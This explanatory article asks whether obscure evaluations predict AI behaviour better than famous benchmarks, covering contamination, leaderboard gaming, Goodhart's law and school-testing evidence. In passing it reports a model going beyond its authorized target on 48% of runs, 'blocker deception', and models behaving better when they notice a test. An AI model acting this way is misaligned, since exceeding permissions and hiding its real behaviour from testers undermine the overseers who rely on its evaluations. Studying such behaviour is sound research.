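# Do low-profile evaluations predict real-world AI behavior better than headline benchmarks?

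## Headline benchmarks, low-profile evaluations and what they are meant to predict

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and journalists use them to judge what it can do. A few benchmarks get most of this attention, but many people suspect that obscure or secret tests better predict how a model will behave in use.

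A *headline benchmark* is a test whose scores appear widely in model launches, on leaderboards and in the press. A *low-profile evaluation* is one that few developers report or watch, whether or not its questions are public. Few studies have compared how well the two kinds predict the same real-world outcome, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes the traditional recipe for a benchmark: split data into a training set and a test set, let builders do anything they like with the training set, rank their models on the test set, and let them compete. Benchmark results have changed the direction of whole research programs. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a long slump in AI funding to a 1987 speech benchmark on which the best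 AI could not beat plain statistical methods. It links the later revival to ImageNet, an image-classification contest that a neural network won easily in 2012.

The split is much less clean for language models, because developers train them on enormous collections of text that may include the test. *Contamination* is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets two conditions for drawing general conclusions from a good score. The training data must be free of contamination, and the model must have learned the concepts behind the questions.

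A tester gives the model each task with a prompt, often inside a scaffold (software that lets the model run code, call tools and take many steps). The tester then grades the result with an answer key or software tests, or has a person or another language model grade it. The score is usually the share of tasks the model passes.

Each of these choices can change the score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) says that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the computing power a model may use for an answer, and that these often differ from the set-up in real products. They can also differ between the models in one table. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports scores on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 49.1% and Google's Gemini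 4 Carbon 41.1%, but Fable ran at the "Xhigh" effort setting and Carbon at "Medium". More effort does not always help, since Fable cost more and scored lower at its maximum setting than at Xhigh. The list of tasks can also vary. When OpenAI compared its GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, it noted that Fable's leaderboard results left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

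Benchmark scores are also noisy. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes graders that reject correct answers because of a strict formatting rule, and repeat runs of one model that differ by several percentage points, while many published scores lack confidence intervals. Model graders also make errors. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, cite an industrial benchmark on which a language-model judge scored 0.61 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. Human experts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82 on the same sample.

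### How a few scores come to dominate

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the best count of the benchmarks developers advertise. It covers the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and identifies 231 benchmarks. The most popular, a high-school mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analyzed, the tenth most frequent in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Only one developer used each of 63.2% of the benchmarks in its launches. Whether a benchmark counts as "headline" is therefore a matter of degree.

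Being a headline benchmark is weak evidence of a test's quality. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's mentions in that year's launches came after the report. Developers have reasons to keep quoting a flawed test, since rivals' published scores make comparison possible and a launch is also an advertisement. Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks developers choose work mainly as marketing. Anthropic picked the tests in the launch table that Franzen describes, and one of its two new models led on 13 of the 15 lines.

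Independent leaderboards limit that freedom by running the same tests on every model, and some combine the results into one score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2, on an index that combines many tests. Such an index also raises the profile of those tests, because each one counts toward a ranking that buyers read.

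This attention brings *optimization pressure*, the effort developers put, knowingly or not, into raising a particular score. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks they have become good at it. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), he writes that raising scores is expensive but much better understood than building a meaningful benchmark at the frontier. Some of an increase may be real improvement. The part that does not carry over to other tasks of the same kind is *test-specific gain*. Pressure can also hasten *saturation*, where the best models' scores bunch so close to a test's ceiling that it no longer separates them.

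### Fame, secrecy and resemblance to real use

Tests differ in how well known they are, whether their questions are public, and how closely their tasks resemble the work people give a model. These properties don't always go together in practice, but people who distrust famous benchmarks often treat them as one when they recommend "private, realistic tests that nobody games".

AIME 2025 and SWE-bench Verified are both famous and public. AIME 2025 tests competition mathematics, which few users need, while SWE-bench Verified's tasks are bugs that people reported in real software projects, so they are much closer to a programmer's daily work.

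ARC-AGI-3 is a famous test made up of interactive puzzle games, some of which its organizers keep secret for scoring. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, gives its ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9% near the top. Questions that organizers keep from developers and the public form a *held-out test set*. Machine learning competitions have long used such sets. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that organizers rank entrants on a public leaderboard by their results on a secret test set.

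AssetOpsBench, by contrast, is public but low-profile. It tests whether AI agents can help to run and maintain industrial equipment such as chillers and compressors, and anyone can download its scenarios. It has a following among researchers, with more than 1,600 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by Patel and colleagues' count, but it is not among the fifteen benchmarks that developers advertised most in 2025. It is also realistic for a plant engineer, though not every obscure public test is realistic. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, compares new models by having them draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a task that almost nobody needs done.

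Finally, a test can be obscure and unpublished but closely tied to a real incident. OpenAI built one after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An in-house test like this may be secret from the public, but the developer who wrote it can still train against it, so it is not fully held out.

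None of the three properties is fixed. Humanity's Last Exam came out in 2025 and was the ninth most popular benchmark in that year's launches. Secret questions can leak. Resemblance depends on the user, since AssetOpsBench resembles a maintenance crew's work much more than a law firm's. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of tasks can stand in for general ability, because every test is specific to some context.

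If AssetOpsBench predicted AI performance on maintenance work better than AIME does, the reason could be that developers ignore it or that its tasks are maintenance tasks. We couldn't tell which from that result alone. A clean comparison would change one property and hold the other two constant.

### What a test could predict

"Real-world behavior" covers at least three outcomes. One is the quality of work, meaning whether a model's code, drafts or analyses are good enough to use. The research group Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Quality can also mean the effect on the user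 over time. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) warns against mistaking what people achieve with an AI's help for a lasting gain in their own ability.

Another outcome is the rate of misbehavior, such as how often a model lies about its work or exceeds its permissions. Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks among the 231 in launch announcements. Such tests tend to appear in system cards, the long technical documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on "blocker deception". Developers can write scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, or they can run a *deployment simulation*, replaying past user conversations through a new model to forecast how it will behave after release. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the forecast inaccurate if the model behaves better when it notices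 the test.

Individual incidents are even harder to predict. Whether a particular model breaks into a particular system in June depends on who gave it which task and what access. A test may show that a kind of incident is possible, or change how likely a forecaster thinks it is, but it can hardly predict when one will happen. In the Hugging Face case, the test came after the incident.

A forecast can also take several forms, and a test may be good for one and useless for another.

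- **A level** is an absolute amount, such as the share of a company's tasks that a model will complete. A buyer who wants to know whether a model is good enough needs this.
- **An order of models** is enough for a buyer who has already decided to use some model and only has to pick one.
- **A direction of change** concerns whether the next version will be better or worse at something. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis' main index over its predecessor and lost 14 on a component of the firm's coding index, where it left out key facts more often. The two scores point in opposite directions for the same upgrade.
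- **A rate** is how often an event happens per conversation or task. Rare events need very large tests. If a tester sees no failure in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence, and over a million tasks that would be ten thousand failures.

Rankings can hold while scores change, even on nearly identical material. Patel and colleagues describe an AssetOpsBench agent competition with 149 teams. On its planning track, the hidden evaluation ranked teams in roughly the same order as the public leaderboard, but the average score was 11.3 points lower. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that model rankings often carry over to other datasets and tasks. The paper accepts this for models with the same training data on related tasks, but no launch table meets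 that condition.

### Predictive validity and rank correlation

*Predictive validity* is how closely test scores track a later outcome that the test is meant to forecast. Patel and colleagues use a narrower version, the correlation between models' ranks on the questions used for scoring and their ranks on material outside that set. This version is easier to measure, but the outcome is usually another test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds a requirement of *incremental validity*, which means that a test should supply information beyond what general indicators of capability already give. This is hard to meet because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A single dimension, called a *general capability factor*, can often account for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks.

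A *rank correlation* is a number from -1 to 1 that says how far two tests or outcomes put models in the same order. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. The common version is Spearman's, written ρ. Rank the models on both measures, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. With n models and no ties,

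ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose that five models, A to E, turn out to rank 1 to 5 in deployment, and that two tests had ranked them beforehand.

| Model | Deployment | Headline test | Low-profile test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The headline test ranks four models one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The low-profile test ranks two models one place off, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The low-profile test therefore appears to be the better predictor.

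The low-profile test's lead of 0.9 to 0.8 is slight. With five models, ρ can only change in steps of 0.1, so no smaller lead was possible. If A and B were nearly equal in deployment, a slightly different month of data could have put B first, and the headline test would then have scored 0.9 and the low-profile test 0.8. Either score could also be luck. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 8 give a correlation of at least 0.8 and 5 give at least 0.9, so a random ranking would reach 0.8 about one time in fifteen. By the standard approximation, a gap between 0.8 and 0.9 becomes statistically significant at around sixty models, or somewhat fewer if the two tests make similar mistakes.

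Real studies seldom have that many. In the AssetOpsBench competition, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 on the planning track, with 20 teams, and -0.13 on the execution track, with 13. The 95% interval for the execution track ran from about -0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive. Ties also make the planning result less reliable, since the 20 teams had only eight different public scores. Correlations also tend to be lower when the models compared are similar in ability than when they range widely.

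There are three main views on which tests best predict real-world behavior. One is that attention makes a test less informative, because developers optimize for famous tests and their scores come to reflect gains that are specific to the test. Another is that famous tests predict about as well as obscure ones, because most tests largely measure the same general capability. The third is that resemblance to real use matters more than fame or secrecy, so a realistic test should predict well even if it is famous and its questions are public.

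## The case that attention makes a test less informative

People who prefer low-profile tests often appeal to a rule from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies the better-known general form of Goodhart's law to AI leaderboards: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell came to much the same view of social statistics in the 1970s. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell gave the example of school tests, which are a fair sign of achievement under ordinary teaching but a poor one when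 teachers make the scores their goal.

The argument applies easily to AI, because developers work hardest to raise the scores that journalists and rivals will look up. They have little reason to raise a score that nobody reads, so a model's result on an obscure test is a by-product of whatever made the model better in general, which is what a buyer wants to know about. On this view, an obscure test doesn't have to be harder, more realistic or secret to be more informative, as long as developers have ignored it.

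People online call the practice "benchmaxxing". *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) applies the word to a week in September 2026 when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models and advertised their scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest at 75.4%, against 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that this was the real order. Developers ran their own models but took many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or from one another's announcements. Anthropic's older Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. A developer can also search for the set-up that best suits its own model, and the choice can make a large difference. SWE-agent, a coding scaffold, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the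 model.

Academic critics share the complaint. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 critical publications from 2014 through 2024 and found gaming and misaligned incentives among the recurring problems. The review deliberately collected critiques, so the number of publications shows that the worry is common but doesn't measure how inaccurate the scores are.

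### A model of a benchmark score

A little algebra shows when optimization pressure would spoil a test and when it would do no harm. Suppose that a model's score s is the sum of its capability c at the kind of task in the test, its test-specific gain g, and noise e:

s = c + g + e

Each part varies from model to model, with standard deviations σc, σg and σe (a standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average). If the three parts are unrelated, the only thing that the score has in common with capability is c itself, so their covariance is σc². The variance of the score is σc² + σg² + σe². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between score and capability:

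r = σc² / (σc × √(σc² + σg² + σe²)) = σc / √(σc² + σg² + σe²)

This formula includes the spread of gains but not their average. If three models have true capabilities of 70, 66 and 62, and every developer gains 6 points from optimizing, the scores are 76, 72 and 68, and the order is preserved. If the gains are instead 0, 6 and 12, the average is still 6 points, but the scores are 70, 72 and 74, and the order is reversed. Even equal gains would mislead a buyer who needs to know a model's absolute capability, because every score would be 6 points too high.

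Now suppose that capability has a spread of 5 points across models and gains have a spread of 4. On a test with 500 questions, a model that gets 70% right has a sampling error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. The correlation is then

r = 5 / √(25 + 16 + 4.2) ≈ 0.74

If every model gained equally, the correlation between score and capability would be 5 / √29.2, or about 0.93. If all the components follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models would be the more capable one 88% of the time when gains are equal and 77% of the time when they vary. Adding questions to the test with varying gains would barely help, because even an unlimited number would only raise the correlation to 0.78. An obscure test without gains does better at the same length, but with only 100 questions, noise alone would lower its correlation to 0.74.

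The case for obscure tests depends heavily on the assumed spread of 4 points. It also depends on gains being unrelated to capability, which they may not be. The richest developers might build the best models and also optimize hardest. If the correlation between gain and capability is 0.5, the score's correlation with capability rises to 0.87, because the gains then exaggerate real differences more often than they hide them. If weaker developers optimize harder to keep up, and the correlation between gain and capability is -0.5, the score's correlation with capability falls to 0.60. To conclude from Goodhart's law that a famous test will rank models badly, we also need evidence that developers gain unequally and that the gains don't simply follow capability.

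### Choosing the best of many versions

The best-documented example of attention making a test less informative is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that became a standard way to compare chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model. Visitors write new prompts every day, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak or memorize. One might therefore expect the leaderboard to be hard to game.

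Singh and colleagues examined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the rating they liked best. In the three months before it released Llama 4 in 2025, Meta tested 27 versions, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 active over the same period, and academic laboratories had none.

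Publishing only the best version's score raises scores even if the versions are equally good, because each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the developer keeps the luckiest. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about two standard errors too high, or 4 points on the 500-question test above. The best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so Meta's 27 versions would have given it only a small edge over Google's 10, but a much larger one over a laboratory that entered a single version.

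Singh and colleagues tried this on the live leaderboard by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a developer could have published the higher rating. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of that difference may be real, and choosing the better version is ordinary product development.

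The paper is less clear about the size of the effect in its simulations. It reports a benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Many of its contributors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Two standard errors is also close to the most that luck could add. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes on a fixed set of questions, and luck that they all share cannot lift one above the rest. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation for a family of small models on two public tests. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the source of luck, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in one of the tests as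 the source. The best score of 27 versions would then be about 1.5 standard errors too high in the first case and 0.6 in the second. By their own measure, which is based on how large a lead must be to count as significant, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 unrelated ones. The reduction is probably smaller on Chatbot Arena, where different visitors judge each version.

Hidden selection also matters less when a ranking is already mostly noise. Yang and Chen checked 394 leads of one model over the next-ranked one on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 were too small to be reliable even if every developer had tested only one version. Hidden selection can still matter for the other three. For example, the third-placed model's lead loses its statistical support if its developer privately tried three or more versions.

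### Fitting the format

A developer can also adapt a model to the way a test awards points. Meta's launch text for Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison reproduces, advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The downloadable model was different. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Visitors choosing between two replies at a glance tended to like such replies.

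LMArena then tested the public version, and AiNews reported that several older models beat it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference", and announced a change of policy. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had labeled its customized version experimental.

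The case shows that a developer can raise a famous score a lot without improving its product, but it is a mixed example of Goodhart's law. Part of the problem was that Meta reported one model's rating while releasing another. If Meta had released the version it reported, some of the gain might have carried over to real conversations, because people who want to chat get some value from friendlier, better formatted replies. Those replies would have been of little use to a company using the model to process invoices.

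### Training on similar tasks

Developers whose models appear on Chatbot Arena collect the prompts that visitors type, and some collect far more than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. This is partly because the site showed some companies' models much more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. Entering extra private versions also brings in more data.

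To measure the data's effect, the team trained copies of a model on mixtures containing different shares of it, with the total amount of training held constant. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test whose results closely track the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. This is fairly direct evidence of a test-specific gain, and developers' unequal access to the data is a reason to expect the gain to differ between them, as the model above requires. The experiment does not show whether the companies with the most data trained on it in this way, or how much of their lead came from doing so.

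Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks something similar happens across the industry. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he said he was puzzled that models did very well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. In ordinary use, a model that did well on tests could introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

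Sutskever's explanation starts with how developers choose training data. For pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, they used to take all the data they could get, but for reinforcement learning, when a model attempts tasks and learns from the grades, they have to decide which tasks to build. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams building these tasks. He suggests that the teams want the model to look good at launch, so they take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to. He also believes that models generalize much worse than people do. Together, these could explain why models scored better on evaluations than their usefulness would suggest.

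Sutskever compares two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks that models resemble the first.

This argument depends largely on models generalizing poorly. If a model generalized well, practice on test-like tasks would give it broader skill, and its higher score would reflect real progress. Sutskever presented the account as a possible explanation, based partly on hearsay, and he offered another, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. He had no measurements of which tests were copied in training, or how much. The models he described are more than a year old, and newer ones may generalize better.

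If he is right, obscurity protects a test only when its tasks differ from those developers train for. Scores on a set of competition mathematics problems that no developer had heard of would still show much of the gain from training aimed at AIME.

### Training on the questions themselves

The crudest method is to train on the test. Hasan, Babar and colleagues did this on purpose in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), using HELM-lite, a group of ten public test sets from Stanford researchers. They trained six old, small language models on the questions and answers from nine of the ten sets. The largest model had 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

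A version of the model BART with just 69 million parameters then beat the top public leaderboard score on all nine sets. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it scored 88.5%, compared with 80.9% for the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On OpenBookQA, the set left out of training in that run, it scored 0%, compared with Claude's 97.2%. When the researchers varied which set they left out, it averaged 6.8% on the unseen set.

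The experiment proves that a model with almost no ability can score very high on public questions. Hasan and colleagues call it a deliberate worst case, and customers would soon notice that such a model can do nothing else. The more realistic worry is contamination, which raises a capable model's score by a smaller amount. Researchers estimate this gain by comparing scores on old and new questions. Obscurity removes the motive to seek it, but the questions of an obscure public test can still end up in training data by accident.

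### Evidence from schools

Very few AI studies have checked a famous test against a similar one that developers had no reason to optimize for. Education researchers made this kind of comparison in the 1990s, when American states began to attach rewards and penalties to their own school tests. They could compare state results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students across the country. Students get no individual NAEP scores, and schools got none at the time, so teachers had little to gain by preparing a class for it.

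Kentucky introduced a high-stakes test in 1992 that it had designed partly to match NAEP's content. A 1998 study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron of the research organization RAND found that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. In mathematics, NAEP scores rose only about a quarter as much as state scores, and states without Kentucky's test had similar NAEP gains. *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that Koretz later told a panel the state gains were "bogus". In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky educators gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the early gains than better knowledge or skills.

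Kentucky's fourth graders did later improve on NAEP reading. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that a reanalysis found their gain between 1994 and 1998 statistically significant. The early scores were misleading about how much children had learned by 1994, but the schools may still have been improving.

Texas had higher stakes and larger gains. Students had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how officials judged teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP, measured in standard deviations. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, about as much as in the rest of the country. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics,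 where Texas clearly outpaced the nation on NAEP, though its gain on the state test was still larger.

The gap between white and Black students also changed differently on the two tests. It widened slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test, where by 1998 it was about half the size of the NAEP gap. One possible cause is that schools with many poor and minority students spent more time on test preparation, so their scores rose more than their students' skills did. Some white students may also have reached the top of the state test's scale, which would narrow the gap artificially.

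In a side study, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took the state's tests. State mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on another mathematics test among individual students, but only 0.02 among school averages. Correlations normally rise when scores are averaged by school, because averaging removes much of the noise. The correlations among the three outside tests did rise, from 0.53 to 0.57 at the student level to 0.71 to 0.88 at the school level.

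Unequal gains would produce this pattern. If schools differ in how hard they drill, a school's average reflects drilling as well as skill. Classmates have had the same drilling, so differences between their scores still reflect skill. In AI, developers correspond to schools, so a headline benchmark might rank one company's models correctly but fail to rank companies. But Klein and colleagues did not measure drilling, and they are reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools not chosen to be representative. With so few schools, the true school-level correlation could easily be anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.5.

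*Source of Lake Wobegon*, named after a fictional town where all the children are above average, argues that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin and that supporters of this explanation leave out deliberate cheating by educators. The dispute matters for AI because the remedies differ. Guarding the questions on a famous test would keep it safe if the inflated scores came from teachers who cheated because they could get at the questions, but it would not be enough if they came from ordinary preparation.

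AI training differs from schooling in several ways. A school day has a fixed length, so an hour of test practice replaces an hour of something else. A developer can add test-like training without cutting anything else by using more money and computing power, so optimizing for a test is less likely to make a model worse at other work. On the other hand, a model can memorize thousands of answers word for word, as the HELM-lite experiment shows, which a class of nine-year-olds could not do. Texas schools also had only one state test to prepare for, whereas AI developers advertise dozens of benchmarks. Training for that many different tests may come close to training for general ability.

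NAEP is also an unusually good comparison test because it covers much the same subjects as the state tests, so a difference in trends is hard to attribute to content. Famous and obscure AI benchmarks often differ in content as well as in fame, as AIME and AssetOpsBench do. NAEP is not a real-world outcome, and none of these studies followed students into jobs to see which test had predicted their performance.

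NAEP was well known enough to be called "the nation's report card", but a teacher's career did not depend on it. The school studies therefore support the claim that scores inflate when the people being judged can benefit from raising them, which is narrower than the claim that fame inflates scores. A famous AI benchmark could stay informative if developers had little to gain from a higher score, and a little-known one could quickly become uninformative if a large customer began choosing models by it.

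## The case that famous tests predict about as well

Attention from researchers can raise every model's score on a test and still leave the models in the right order. This possibility is central to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's defense of famous benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published as a book in October 2026. Statisticians traditionally told researchers to keep test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and ran model after model on them. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the statisticians' reasoning they should have failed, yet the field made real progress by competing on them.

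According to Hardt, model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, though accuracy figures don't, even when the datasets are similar. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely agrees with their ranking on the much bigger ImageNet, which in turn agrees with rankings on many other datasets. A test with inflated scores could therefore be as useful as one without them to a buyer who only has to pick a model. And if most tests largely measure one general capability, a famous test and an obscure one should rank models similarly.

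### What repeated testing reveals

The statisticians were worried about teams using test scores to change their models. A test score is a fair estimate of a model's accuracy on new questions as long as the test had no influence on the model. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that this stops being true once a team changes its model in response to an earlier score. The team may keep changes that happened to suit those particular questions, which raises its score but not its accuracy on new questions. Researchers call this *adaptive overfitting*. It is one source of test-specific gain, and it can happen even if the team never sees the answers.

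*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant who knows none of the answers could exploit a leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and then gives each question the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave. The remaining sheets are, on average, slightly more accurate than chance on these questions, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. The final sheet should get about 61% of the 4,000 questions right, but only 50% of any others. The best of the 1,000 random sheets would score only about 52.6% on the leaderboard.

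*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the general rule for how much reusing a test can distort its scores. If researchers choose k models without looking at any scores, the largest error in their scores on a test of n questions is at most proportional to √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k / n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first bound by about 1.4 and the second by 10. Popular benchmarks have had many thousands of submissions, so the theory allows for severe distortion of their scores.

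### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals less about the test data. It compares each new entry with the entrant's previous best. If the new entry is better by more than a fixed margin, the entrant sees its score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many entries it makes. Random changes will nearly always return the same score, so the entrant learns almost nothing from them. For k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's worst-case error grows as the cube root of (log k)/n, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

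Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest to predict the quality of photos, and the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard. In the top ten, two entries swapped places on the final ranking and three changed places on the public one. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when entrants are honest.

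Later studies found limits. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that allows severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable, but that the number of questions it needs for a given accuracy is proportional to the number of accounts an entrant has.

The Ladder also helps explain why ordinary benchmarks have lasted. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule, so small, lucky fluctuations have little influence on what they try next. Hardt's book likewise credits the field's norms more than its statistical methods.

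Other features of real benchmarks also limit overfitting. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a score reveals less about the right answer to any one question than it would on a yes-or-no test. When Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet, starting from a good model's predictions, their best method gained about 3% from 5,000 queries. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers make very similar predictions. Testing another model much like the last therefore adds little risk that chance will produce a misleading result.

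### Rebuilding ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether almost ten years of competition on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had made their scores less reliable. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same image sources and annotation instructions as the originals, then ran old and recent models on them.

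Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as a selection from the more than 60 ImageNet models shows.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
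| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
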